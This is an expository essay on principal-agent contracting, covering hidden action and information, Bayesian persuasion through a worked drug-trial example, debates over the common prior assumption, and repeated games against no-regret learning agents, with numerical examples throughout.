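# Contracting when the principal can anticipate the agent's private information

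## What changes when the agent knows something the principal does not?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party sets the terms on which another party acts and the two want different things. In an early paper on the subject, Ross (1973) described agency as a relationship in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. Employees do this for employers, and Ross also counted the state and the governed as a case. Economists have since broadened the terms, so that the principal is the party who moves first and commits to something, and the agent is the party who reacts. A drug company that designs a clinical trial is then a principal, and the regulator who reads the results is an agent, although she works for the public and not for the company.

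Contracts, auctions, taxes and persuasion all fit this description, and much of the difficulty in them comes from what the principal does not know. A principal who knew everything the agent knows and saw everything she does could usually name the action he wanted and pay her just enough to take it. But an employer may not know how hard a job is for the person he hires, and a company may not know what a regulator has already heard about its drug.

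### The order of moves

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, describe a single encounter between the principal and the agent, which they call the stage game because they later repeat it many times. The principal commits to a policy, p. The agent sees the policy and chooses a response, r. The payoffs also depend on the state of the world, y, which neither party controls. The agent's payoff is U(r, p, y) and the principal's is V(r, p, y). In an employment contract, the policy is a schedule of payments, the response is the worker's effort, and the state is how difficult the job turns out to be. When the parties do not know the state, each cares about their average payoff over the states that might occur.

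The agent may also have a private signal, which is any information about the state or herself that the principal does not see. The principal commits without knowing this signal, which the agent has by the time she responds.

Commitment means that the principal cannot revise the policy after the agent has responded. If an employer could withhold a bonus after the work was done, the bonus would motivate little work, because the worker would expect him to withhold it. But before committing, the principal has to work out how the agent would respond to each possible policy. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, summarize the classical solution, in which he picks the policy that gives him the highest payoff given the agent's best response. They then ask how he can anticipate that response when neither he nor the agent knows the state.

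### Hidden action and hidden information

Under hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 1982 model by the economist Roger Myerson in which the agent has both a private type and a private action. Separating the two helps, because the principal can still predict what the agent will do when only her action is hidden.

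*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a numerical example of hidden action. The agent can do nothing, which costs her nothing and earns the principal nothing. Some effort costs her 1 and earns him either 1 or 7 with equal probability. Full effort costs her 2 and earns him 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. He sees the result but not the effort, so he can pay her only for results. He also cannot fine her, because limited liability rules out negative payments.

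His best contract pays 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing for anything else. On average, full effort then earns her 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, and some effort earns her the same, 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Economists conventionally assume that the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour, so she chooses full effort and he keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 on average. He pays nothing for the result worth 1 because it is three times as likely under some effort as under full effort, so rewarding it would make her prefer some effort.

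The principal's payoff here depends on the convention that the agent breaks ties in his favour. If she chose some effort instead of full effort, he would get only 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The usual defence of the convention, which Dütting and colleagues repeat, is that a slightly higher payment would make her strictly prefer full effort, so he can secure it for almost no extra money.

If the principal could see the agent's effort, he would pay her 2 for full effort and keep 4, so hidden action costs him 0.5. He can still calculate what she will do under any contract, because he knows her costs and the odds.

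That calculation fails when the agent has hidden information, because the same policy draws different responses depending on what she knows. *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) classifies such problems by which party acts. In screening, the less informed party acts, as when a seller designs an auction without knowing what the buyers would pay. In signalling, the better informed party acts, as when the owner of a used car decides how much to disclose about it. The paper separates both from hidden-action contracts, where the problem is that the agent has no stake of her own in the outcome. A principal who commits to a policy before an agent with a private signal responds is in the screening position, even if there are other things he cannot observe.

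### The rule and the signal

A task is worth 4 to the principal and costs the agent either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Only the agent knows which. The principal offers a price, and the agent accepts or rejects it.

To predict the agent's answer, the principal needs to know both her cost and the rule by which she decides. He may be sure that she accepts any price that covers her cost, but not know what that cost is. Or he may have seen her accounts and still misjudge her, because she rejects offers she finds stingy, or because she is new to the trade and still learning which offers to take. In repeated dealings, the rule that turns the history and the current policy into her response is called her learner, and it may not be as simple as "accept if the price covers the cost".

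Classical theory mostly takes the agent's rule as given and focuses on her signal. It assumes that the parties share a common prior, one probability distribution over states that both hold and know each other to hold, and that the agent maximises her average payoff. These assumptions determine her rule, but the principal still does not know a signal that only she has received. To learn it, he would need something like an information oracle, a device that gives him, for any policy he might choose now, the information her learner would reveal.

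The task shows how much a principal loses if he knows the rule but not the agent's signal, which here is her cost. If he also knows her cost, he offers exactly 1 or exactly 2 and earns 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. If he does not, his best single price is 2, which she always accepts and which earns him 2. A price of 1 would earn him 3, but she would accept it only half the time, for an average of 1.5. The 0.5 he loses on average goes to the agent, who keeps a surplus of 1 whenever her cost is low. This surplus is her information rent, and she gets it because he does not know what she knows.

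Asking the agent her cost does not help much, since an agent with a cost of 1 would say 2. In Myerson's model, as Gan and colleagues describe it, the principal announces in advance how he will act on each report. By the revelation principle, some optimal scheme makes honesty her best choice. Suppose the principal hires an agent who reports a cost of 2 with probability x, and pays her 2 if he hires her. An agent with a cost of 1 could gain x on average by lying, so the principal must leave her a profit of at least x for telling the truth. He then earns 3 − x from the low-cost agent and 2x from the high-cost one, for an average of 1.5 + 0.5x. This is highest at x = 1, where he pays everybody 2 and earns 2 as before.

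In this example the rent is a pure transfer, because the agent does the task in either case. Private information can also destroy value. If the task is worth 2.5 to the principal instead of 4, he does better with a price of 1, which earns him 0.75 on average, than with a price of 2, which earns him 0.5. The high-cost agent then turns him down, although the task is worth more to him than it costs her. A principal who knew the cost would earn 1 on average, and the difference of 0.25 is lost to both of them.

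Principals often spend money to learn more of what the agent knows. Gan and colleagues mention interviews and internships, which give an employer his own signal about the candidate before he sets the terms. In the original version of the task, a test that revealed the agent's cost would be worth up to 0.5 to the principal each time.

### The drug trial

A policy need not involve payment. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a principal who cannot pay the agent or otherwise change her payoffs, and can influence her only by choosing what information she gets. Their opening example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to influence a judge. Camara and colleagues adapt this example to a clinical drug trial.

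The drug is of high or low quality. Neither the company nor the regulator knows which, and both put the chance of high quality at 1/3. The regulator gains 1 if she approves a high-quality drug or rejects a low-quality one. The company gains 1 from any approval. The company's policy is the design of the trial, which fixes the probability of each result for each quality. The regulator's response is a plan for which results will lead her to approve. She learns from the trial's result, but the company sees it too, so she has no private signal.

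The regulator considers wrongly approving a drug as bad as wrongly rejecting one, so she approves when she thinks high quality is at least as likely as low. With no trial, she puts the probability of high quality at 1/3 and rejects every drug. If a trial fully reveals quality, she approves only the high-quality drugs, which are 1/3 of the total. The company can double the approval rate with a deliberately imprecise trial that high-quality drugs always pass and low-quality drugs pass half the time. Out of every six drugs, two are high-quality and pass, two are low-quality and pass, and two are low-quality and fail. A drug that passes is therefore equally likely to be high or low quality, so the regulator is willing to approve it, and the approval rate is 2/3.

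| Trial | Approval rate | Share of right decisions by the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2/3 |
| Fully revealing | 1/3 | 1 |
| Best for the company | 2/3 | 2/3 |

No trial can do better for the company. By the rules of probability, the regulator's beliefs after the trial must average to her prior belief of 1/3. She approves a drug only if her belief is at least 1/2. If she approves a share a of all drugs, her average belief is therefore at least a/2, so a cannot exceed 2/3. For any prior chance q below one half, the same argument limits the share approved to 2q. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prior chance of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

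The regulator knows exactly how the company designed the trial and why, but the company chose the design so that she gains nothing from the result. She decides correctly two times out of three, as she would by rejecting every drug without a trial. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of the example hold widely. When the agent takes the action the principal likes least, she is certain that it is correct, and when she does what he wants, she is indifferent between that and another action. If a pass made the regulator strictly prefer approval, the company could gain by letting a few more bad drugs pass.

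All of this depends on the company being committed to reporting the trial's result truthfully. A company that could relabel a failed trial as a pass would always do so. The regulator would then learn nothing from a pass and would go back to rejecting everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong and defend it case by case. Drug trials are among their better cases, because a company has to submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand and departing from it invalidates the study. They also show that the outcomes are the same when the principal sees the result privately and can withhold some of it, as long as the agent can verify whatever the principal sends and knows which trial he chose.

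The assumption that the company knows the regulator's starting belief exactly is harder to accept. Suppose she puts the chance of high quality at 0.3 instead of 1/3. A pass then raises her belief only to about 0.46, and she rejects every drug. The approval rate falls from 2/3 to 0, below the 1/3 that a fully revealing trial would have secured. The company has misjudged her rule, even though she has received no secret information.

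### The work-or-shirk contract

The other example comes from the appendix to the full version of the paper by Camara and colleagues. A principal hires an agent for a task of unknown difficulty, which is the state. Success is worth 2 to him and failure is worth nothing. She can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk, at no cost. He sees whether the task succeeds but not whether she worked, and again he cannot fine her. Both parties hold the following common prior, and neither has any further information.

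| State | Chance | If she works | If she shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.1 | success | success |
| Moderate | 0.8 | success | failure |
| Impossible | 0.1 | failure | failure |

Work thus succeeds with probability 0.9 and shirking with probability 0.1. To find the best contract, the principal can use a general method that Dütting and colleagues trace to Grossman and Hart. For each action, he finds the cheapest payments that will get the agent to choose it, then compares his profit from each action.

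Shirking takes no effort, so the agent shirks if the principal pays her nothing, and he earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the trivial tasks. To get her to work, he should pay only for success, since any payment for failure makes shirking more attractive. If he pays w for success, she gets 0.9w − 1 from working and 0.1w from shirking. She works if 0.8w is at least 1, so the lowest payment he can offer is 1/0.8 = 1.25. He then earns 0.9 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.675, which is more than 0.2, so this is his best contract.

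The payment exceeds her cost because her effort makes a difference only when the task is moderate. The payment has to make up for the possibility that the task is impossible, in which case she works without being paid, and the possibility that it is trivial, in which case she would have been paid without working. In the full version, Camara and colleagues report a payment of 5 for the case in which everybody knows the task is moderate. This must be a slip, because their own formula gives 1, and a principal who paid 5 for a success worth 2 would do better to offer nothing. The published conference version leaves out the contract example, so it contains no correction.

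The agent's average gain is 0.9 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.125. This gain comes from limited liability. It is not an information rent, because her effort is the only thing she knows that the principal does not. If he could fine her 0.125 for failure and pay her 1.125 for success, she would still be willing to work, but her average gain would be zero and he would earn the whole surplus of 0.8.

As moderate tasks become rarer, the principal must pay more for success to induce work. If the chance of a moderate task is 0.6 and the rest is split evenly, the payment rises to 1.67. Inducing work then earns the principal 0.27, so he does better to offer no payment and collect 0.4 from the trivial tasks. If no tasks were moderate, the agent would succeed equally often whether she worked or shirked, so no contract could make her work.

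The contract is as fragile as the trial. Suppose the true chances stay the same, but the agent believes that the chance of a moderate task is 0.79, with the other 0.21 divided between trivial and impossible. She now expects to gain 0.79 × 1.25 = 0.9875 from working, at a cost of 1, so she shirks, and the principal's average earnings fall from 0.675 to 0.075. Dütting and colleagues count this kind of sensitivity to the exact odds and costs among the general shortcomings of optimal contracts. In this case, the principal can buy some protection cheaply by raising the payment to 1.30, which costs him 0.045 more on average and keeps her working as long as she believes the chance of a moderate task is above about 0.77.

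## What does a common prior tell the principal about the agent?

The drug trial and the work-or-shirk contract both failed when the agent's belief differed slightly from what the principal took it to be. The common prior assumption rules out this mistake, because a principal who knows that the agent shares his beliefs can infer hers from his own. Camara and colleagues therefore write that a common prior provides an information oracle "for free".

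A Bayesian agent revises her beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the response with the highest expected payoff. A principal who knows her prior and her payoffs, and has seen the same history, can repeat her calculation for any policy, including policies he never adopts. The calculation typically gives one response to each policy, because a Bayesian agent gains nothing by randomising.

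Suppose the company and the regulator deal with many drugs in turn, and both learn each drug's true quality after the regulator has decided. Neither knows what share of drugs is high-quality, and both start out treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After h high-quality drugs out of n, both put the chance that the next one is high-quality at (h + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's formula. The company can therefore work out the regulator's belief after each drug without asking her. After 2 out of 7, the chance is 3/9, or 1/3, and the company's best trial passes half of the low-quality drugs, as before. If the next drug is high-quality, the chance rises to 0.4, and the company can pass two thirds of the low-quality drugs and expect approval 80 per cent of the time. If the next drug is low-quality, the chance falls to 0.3 and the best approval rate falls to 60 per cent.

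### Knowing her beliefs, sharing them and being right

A common prior implies that the principal knows what the agent believes, that he believes the same, and that their beliefs are correct. Economists often assume all three at once, but some can hold without the others. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argued that in a fully specified model everybody must know everybody else's prior, but that the priors need not be equal. Camara and colleagues likewise distinguish a designer who does not know the distribution of states from one who knows it but faces participants with different beliefs.

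To predict the agent's response, the principal only needs to know her beliefs. In the work-or-shirk contract, suppose he puts the chance of a moderate task at 0.8 and knows she puts it at 0.79. She works if 0.79 times the payment for success is at least 1, so he raises the payment from 1.25 to about 1.27. She then works, and he expects to earn 0.66 instead of 0.675. The same disagreement cost him 0.6 when he was unaware of it.

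The parties can also share a false belief, in which case the principal may predict the agent's behaviour correctly but misjudge his profit. Suppose both put the chance of a moderate task at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, with the rest split evenly between trivial and impossible tasks in both cases. The principal offers 1.25 and the agent works, as he predicted. But only 80 per cent of the tasks succeed, so he earns 0.6 on average instead of the 0.675 he expected. The agent earns nothing on average, although she would have earned 0.25 by shirking.

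A common prior helps the principal mainly because it gives him an easy way to know what the agent believes. In the classical account, as Collina and colleagues describe it, he anticipates the agent's choice because he has the same beliefs. Hedoin, a philosopher of economics, similarly explains the common prior through symmetric reasoning, in which each party expects the other to draw the conclusions he would draw. But a principal can sometimes learn the agent's beliefs in another way, for instance because a regulator publishes her assessments, and he then does not need a common prior.

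Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, analyze persuasion between parties who openly disagree. In their opening example, a politician (the principal) wants a bureaucrat (the agent) to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit she expects the project to bring to her agency. The two have different priors over this benefit, and each knows the other's.

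| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The politician expects a benefit of 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7, so her effort is 1.7 unless he runs a pilot study first. He expects that a study that fully revealed the benefit would reduce her effort to 1.1 on average. But he could instead run a study that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, she considers a benefit of 2 five times as likely as a benefit of 1, and her effort rises to 1.83. He puts the chance that the benefit is not 1.5 at 90 per cent, so he expects her effort to average 1.8. She puts that chance at 60 per cent and expects her effort to average 1.7, the same as without a study.

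With a common prior, no study could raise the effort he expects, because the bureaucrat's expectation, averaged over the possible results, would equal its starting value. Here he expects to gain because he disagrees with her about the likely result and can predict how she will react to each one. Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is right. If the benefit is 1.5 more than 40 per cent of the time, the study in fact lowers her average effort.

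They also prove a rule for translating the principal's beliefs into the agent's. After any result, he multiplies his own probability for each state by the ratio of her prior to his for that state, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The rule is the same for every trial he might design. In the drug trial, suppose the company puts the chance of high quality at 1/2 and the regulator at 1/3. Her odds on high quality are then half the company's, both before the trial and after any result.

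The best trial does not change, because the company wants approval whatever the drug's quality and the regulator bases her decision on her own belief. The company expects a pass 3/4 of the time, while the regulator expects one 2/3 of the time.

Known disagreement therefore adds little to the mathematics. Alonso and Câmara show that a principal with his own prior chooses as if he shared the agent's prior but had different payoffs, obtained by multiplying his payoff in each state by the ratio of his prior to hers. In the drug trial, the company would choose as if it agreed with the regulator but valued approval at 1.5 for a high-quality drug and 0.75 for a low-quality one. Alonso and Câmara caution that such payoffs are often hard to interpret economically, which is a reason to model the disagreement explicitly.

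These results require both parties to give every possible state some chance and to agree on how likely each result is in each state. If the regulator suspected the company had run the trial carelessly, a pass would change her belief less than the rule predicts, and the company would also have to know about her suspicion.

The agent's belief can even be mistaken. In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025), the state has two dimensions, and the agent knows how often each value of each dimension occurs but ignores the correlation between them. For example, a regulator might know how many drugs are effective and how many are safe, but overlook that the effective ones are more often unsafe. A company that knew about her error could account for it.

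### When the agent also has a private signal

A common prior gives the principal the distribution of the agent's private signal, but not its value. In the task that costs the agent 1 or 2, both parties may know that the two costs are equally likely. At a price of 1.50, the principal can then predict only that she will accept half the time. With a complete oracle, he would know whether she will accept today.

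The oracle that a common prior gives the principal is therefore complete only if the agent knows nothing beyond what the principal has also seen. Otherwise the principal still loses as much as before, an average of 0.5 in the task. Camara and colleagues accept this in their later results, where a better-informed agent causes the principal a loss that he would also face under a common prior.

The prior does not need to be common in the task, because the agent compares the price with her own cost and does not use the average cost of agents like her. Only the principal uses the figure of one half, because he does not know her cost.

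A principal who is unsure of the agent's prior is in much the same position. Aumann argues that everybody must know everybody's prior because a full description of a state includes what each party believes. If the company does not know whether the regulator's prior is 0.3 or 1/3, the model is incomplete, and the modeller should split each state in two. Aumann considers this a tautology, and as a point about models it is hard to dispute. But splitting the states turns the regulator's belief into private information, so the company has a prior over her beliefs but no oracle that reveals them.

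Suppose the company's own estimate of the chance of high quality is 1/3, and it considers the regulator's two possible beliefs equally likely. If it knew her belief, it could achieve an approval rate of 0.62 or 0.67, an average of 0.64. If it doesn't know her belief, its best plan is to design the trial for the more sceptical one. She then approves every drug that passes, whichever belief she holds, and the approval rate is 0.62. Being unsure lowers the company's average approval rate by only about 0.02, far less than being certain and wrong would.

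### The case for a common prior

John Harsanyi introduced the common prior assumption in 1967 and 1968 to analyse games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. Each player has beliefs about the others' payoffs, about their beliefs about his payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this regress with an imaginary lottery that gives each player a type, meaning his payoffs and information. Each player sees only his own type, but everybody knows the odds of the lottery. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, reports Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so all differences in people's probabilities must come from differences in information.

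Economists let people differ in their preferences without asking for a reason, and it is not obvious why they should treat probabilities differently. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, takes up this question from Aumann, who raised it in 1987. Aumann's answer was that tastes are personal, and people can't sensibly ask an expert what their own tastes should be. But they do ask experts about probabilities, try to make unbiased estimates, and criticise each other for wishful thinking.

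Aumann also had a practical reason for assuming a common prior. If beliefs differ only because information differs, an economist can trace an outcome to who knew what. When an agent turns down a price of 1.50 in the task, the economist can infer that her cost is 2. If beliefs could also differ for no reason, she might instead have a cost of 1 and refuse because she is convinced, without evidence, that the principal will never pay.

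Without a common prior, the theory also predicts less. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both win on average. Aumann constructs a zero-sum game with an obvious solution, in which the column player pays the row player 1. If the players hold different priors, each can make the best choice given his own beliefs, avoid the solution entirely, and expect to win 3 from the other.

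The game theorist Ziv Hellman reports a more general worry, that different priors let a modeller generate virtually any outcome. A modeller who may choose the agent's beliefs after seeing her behaviour can explain almost anything. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which cites Morris as an inspiration, sets out to show that relaxing the common prior assumption does not mean that anything can happen. Alonso and Câmara's work on persuasion supports this. They find that once the two priors are fixed, disagreement gives the principal no additional ways to move the agent's beliefs. A theory without common priors needs evidence about what people believe, but a principal needs that evidence anyway.

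### Objections and replies

Critics of the common prior assumption object that people who shared a prior would disagree much less than people do. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

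Suppose it were common knowledge that the company puts the chance of high quality at 0.5 and the regulator puts it at 0.3. Within the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between them, the company arrives at 0.5 whatever it has learned, so its average over the set is 0.5. Likewise, the regulator's average is 0.3. But under a common prior, both averages equal the probability of high quality within that set, so they cannot differ.

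Morris considers perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors to be that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that makes this impossible will fail to explain important features of the world. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Aumann's proof also requires, among other things, that the parties commonly know which prior they share and that each updates on it correctly. Lederman gives six examples in which people share a prior, know each other's opinions and still disagree because one of these further conditions fails.

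This reply preserves the shared prior but does not always help the principal. If he and the agent have the same prior but he does not know that they do, he cannot use his own beliefs to work out hers. Lederman is willing to drop that knowledge, but without it the common prior alone does not give the principal the oracle.

Another objection is that rationality does not require common priors. According to *Rationality of Belief*, economists define rational beliefs by internal consistency alone, just as they define rational preferences, so two people can both be consistent and start from different priors. Collina and colleagues similarly ask where the prior comes from in a complex and changing world, and why the parties should share it.

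Aumann conceded in 1987 that the common prior was the one element of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach. But he thought one could add it as a further principle of rationality. Under this principle, people who have exactly the same information, dislike risk and know each other to be rational never bet against each other. Hanson (2006) also defends the common prior, by asking what people believe about the origin of their priors. If an optimistic regulator accepts that her optimism comes from her upbringing, and that her upbringing has nothing to do with how good drugs are, it is odd for her to keep trusting that optimism. Hanson argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

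Both replies rely on a high standard of rationality, and they are more convincing as advice on forming beliefs than as a description of the agent a principal will meet. Another defence is that shared experience brings different priors together. Whether it does depends on how much data the parties have and how fast they learn from it.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul questioned whether the common prior assumption means anything. He was responding to Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. Gul distinguished two readings of the model. In the first, the states only describe what the players now believe about the world and about each other. There was never a time before they had their information, so a prior for that time has no meaning. In the second, there really was an earlier stage. Gul found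 this approach distinctly non-Bayesian and saw no good reason why the players should have shared the same beliefs at that stage, or had beliefs about their own future actions.

Aumann replied in the same year, and Lederman quotes a sentence from the reply that again describes the assumption as the idea that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. That idea makes sense for people's current beliefs, whether or not an earlier stage existed. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) gives this position a formal basis by characterising two versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. Aumann's theorem suggests how this is possible. If the company and the regulator openly hold beliefs of 0.5 and 0.3, their current beliefs alone show that they have no common prior.

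Gul's objection matters less to a principal than to a theorist who wants to derive equilibrium from rationality. An agent who has always known her own cost never thought it equally likely to be 1 or 2, but the principal can still use those odds because they describe his own current uncertainty.

In a 1987 essay on trading, Robert Wilson argued that game theory would come closer to reality only by repeatedly reducing what it assumes to be common knowledge. The rules of an auction are probably common knowledge among the bidders, but one bidder's probability estimate of another's preferences probably is not. Economists now speak of the Wilson doctrine, the view that a mechanism should not depend on details such as these estimates.

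The defenders' best answer is that the principal benefits from the details when he has them. In the drug trial, suppose a third of drugs really are high-quality and the company knows only a lower limit on the regulator's belief. The company should then design the trial for the most sceptical regulator it might face, and the approval rate it can guarantee depends on how much it knows about that belief.

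| What the company knows about the regulator's belief | Approval rate it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1/3 | 0.67 |
| At least 0.3 | 0.62 |
| At least 0.25 | 0.56 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Nothing | 0.33 |

The trial in the last row fully reveals the drug's quality and comes closest to what Wilson asked for, but it loses half the approvals. Rough knowledge of the distribution of states preserves most of the gain, which supports the economists who have replaced the common prior with approximate agreement about that distribution. In other problems, the principal loses nothing by following Wilson's doctrine. In the task worth 4, he only needs to know that the agent's cost never exceeds 2 to be sure that she will accept his best price of 2.

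Even the last row depends on the assumption that the regulator approves a drug once she is sure it is good. Camara and colleagues prove that if the company assumes nothing about how she responds, no mechanism can guarantee that the company will do nearly as well in the long run as it would with the best fixed trial. A principal who gives up the common prior therefore has to assume something else about the agent.

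## What counts as private information when no prior is assumed?

A principal without a common prior can still learn from experience if he deals with the agent many times. Camara and colleagues therefore repeat the stage game for T rounds. In round t, the principal chooses a policy pₜ, the agent chooses a response rₜ, and both then learn the state yₜ, as the company and the regulator did with each drug.

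The sequence of states is arbitrary. Drug quality may rise, fall, alternate or look random, and any guarantee for the principal must hold in every case. The agent's learner may now randomise, and the principal uses a rule, called a mechanism, that turns the history into his next policy.

### The principal's regret

No mechanism can promise the company a particular approval rate, because all the drugs may turn out to be bad. The company can at most hope to do about as well as it would have done with the best single trial, kept in place throughout. The principal's regret is his average shortfall against that benchmark:

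max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [V(rₜ(p), p, yₜ) − V(rₜ, pₜ, yₜ)]

Here rₜ(p) is the response the agent would have given in round t if the principal had used policy p from the start. A mechanism has no regret if this average falls to zero or below as T grows.

When the other side reacts to the player's moves, it is misleading to leave the history as it was and ask only what a different policy would have earned in each round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this simpler measure describes a situation that cannot occur, in which the player's moves change but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. In their example, the opponent cares only about the player's first move. After one particular opening, the player loses 1 in every later round, whatever he does, and after any other opening he loses nothing. By the simpler measure,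 a player who chose the bad opening has no regret, because no later move would have helped, even though a different opening would have spared him the whole loss.

The principal's regret is what Arora and colleagues call policy regret, the shortfall after taking the opponent's reactions into account. Their example also proves that no player can keep policy regret low against every opponent. If the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, the player can keep it low by repeating each move for much longer than that, so that he mostly sees the opponent's settled reaction to it. Repeating moves does not help against a regulator who never forgets the company's first trial.

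The impossibility result of Camara and colleagues for a principal who assumes nothing about the agent is of the same kind. The learning algorithm behind it need not serve the agent's interests. Collina and colleagues describe one that ignores the agent's payoffs and hurts the principal under the mechanism he uses, although it would have helped him under another. Assuming that the agent looks after her own interests is not enough to avoid the problem if she may have private information.

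### How an agent can look informed

In a standard model, private information is a signal statistically related to the state. The repeated game has a list of states but no probabilities, and nothing in the list makes the next state predictable or unpredictable. But one can still compare the agent's responses with the states afterwards.

Suppose the drugs happen to alternate between high and low quality, and the regulator approves every other drug, starting with the first. Her decisions then match the drugs' quality perfectly. Camara and colleagues treat this as private information whether she has data the company lacks, has noticed a pattern the company missed, or is just lucky. The match does not mean that quality influenced her decisions. She decides before she learns a drug's quality, so she would have rejected the tenth drug even if it had been better.

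The regulator's deciding first does not protect the company, because a guarantee for every learner and every sequence has to cover the cases where the two match by coincidence.

### A regulator who uses her knowledge selectively

Camara and colleagues construct a learner that predicts the states perfectly but uses its predictions only if the first round goes a certain way. In the drug trial, suppose that 49 per cent of the drugs are high-quality, and the company chooses between a trial that passes 95 per cent of the low-quality drugs and one that passes 96 per cent. Both trials pass all the high-quality drugs. A regulator who knows nothing more does best to approve every drug that passes, so the company gets approval for 97 or 98 per cent of its drugs. If she can tell the quality of each drug, she approves only the 49 per cent that are high-quality.

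Which of these regulators the company faces depends on the first round:

| The company's first trial | First drug is high-quality | First drug is low-quality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of low-quality drugs | She follows the trials | She predicts every drug |
| Passes 96% of low-quality drugs | She predicts every drug | She follows the trials |

If the company opens with the 95 per cent trial and the first drug is bad, its approval rate will be 49 per cent whatever it does later. Had it used the 96 per cent trial throughout, the rate would have been 98 per cent. If it opens with the 96 per cent trial, a good first drug causes the same lasting loss. Choosing the opening trial by coin toss still gives the wrong one half the time, with an average regret of about 0.24. Other odds are no better, because the first drug may be the type that makes the more likely opening wrong.

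This regulator behaves strangely, since the first trial has no bearing on the quality of later drugs and a Bayesian would ignore it. But she never does worse than she would by following the trials, so she has no regret in the usual sense.

Her predictions work for one particular list of drugs, and she could do badly on any other if she kept following them. She can instead act on them until the first one fails and then switch to a standard learning algorithm that has no regret on any sequence. Over a long run, one wrong guess adds almost nothing to her average regret. Camara and colleagues use this to prove a stronger impossibility result: for every mechanism, there is a learner with no external regret on any sequence of states and policies, and a sequence of drugs on which the company's regret does not vanish.

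Camara and colleagues compare the problem to one in statistics. Someone who guesses the average of a population without looking at the data will beat the sample average if the guess happens to be right. Statisticians can dismiss such estimators because they fail for almost every value the true average might have. Camara and colleagues found no convincing way to dismiss the selective learner on similar grounds. For example, if all sequences were treated as equally likely, one in which every drug is good would almost never occur, but it is plausible that the world stays the same.

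They also construct a learner who sometimes misuses her knowledge, to show that excluding agents who do suspiciously well would not solve the problem. Unlike the regulator above, who would predict every drug correctly, she gets 51 per cent of her decisions right and deliberately gets the rest wrong. She is right exactly as often as if she had followed the trial, so her regret is zero. The company's approval rate is about 50 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent after the other opening.

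In a contract, the principal may want the agent to use her private information, whereas the company wants the regulator to ignore hers. With the chances given earlier for the work-or-shirk task, the principal pays an uninformed agent 1.25 for success and earns 0.675 on average. If the agent knows how difficult each task is, she will work on the moderate ones for a payment of 1, and he earns 0.9.

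### Three measures of the agent's regret

The usual way to describe self-interest without beliefs is to limit the agent's regret. All three measures below have the same form:

max over h of (1/T) Σₜ [U(h(zₜ), pₜ, yₜ) − U(rₜ, pₜ, yₜ)]

The rule h replaces the agent's response in each round and may depend only on the context zₜ. The measures differ in what the context contains.

| Measure | Replacement rule | What the rule may depend on |
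|---|---|---|
| External regret | h(pₜ) | The current policy |
| Swap regret | h(pₜ, rₜ) | The current policy and the response she gave |
| Counterfactual internal regret (CIR) | h(Iₜ) | The policy and her response under the mechanism, and her responses under every fixed policy |

External regret compares the agent with the best fixed rule from policies to responses. The policy is part of the context because the agent sees it before she responds. If policies can vary continuously, every round may have a different one, and the best rule could then suit its response to each round's state in hindsight. Camara and colleagues therefore treat similar policies as one.

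Swap regret measures how much the regulator could have gained by replacing each response with another, for instance by rejecting the drugs she approved. It is never negative, because the replacement rule can leave every response unchanged. External regret can be negative, and is about −0.49 for the regulator who predicts every drug.

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) interpret swap regret and external regret by treating a player's own actions as signals. A player with no swap regret fully uses the information her actions reveal. If her external regret is also non-negative, that information has no value to her. Camara and colleagues use non-negative external regret in this way to define an uninformed agent.

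By this standard, a player can look informed merely because she adapts. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two states and three actions:

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

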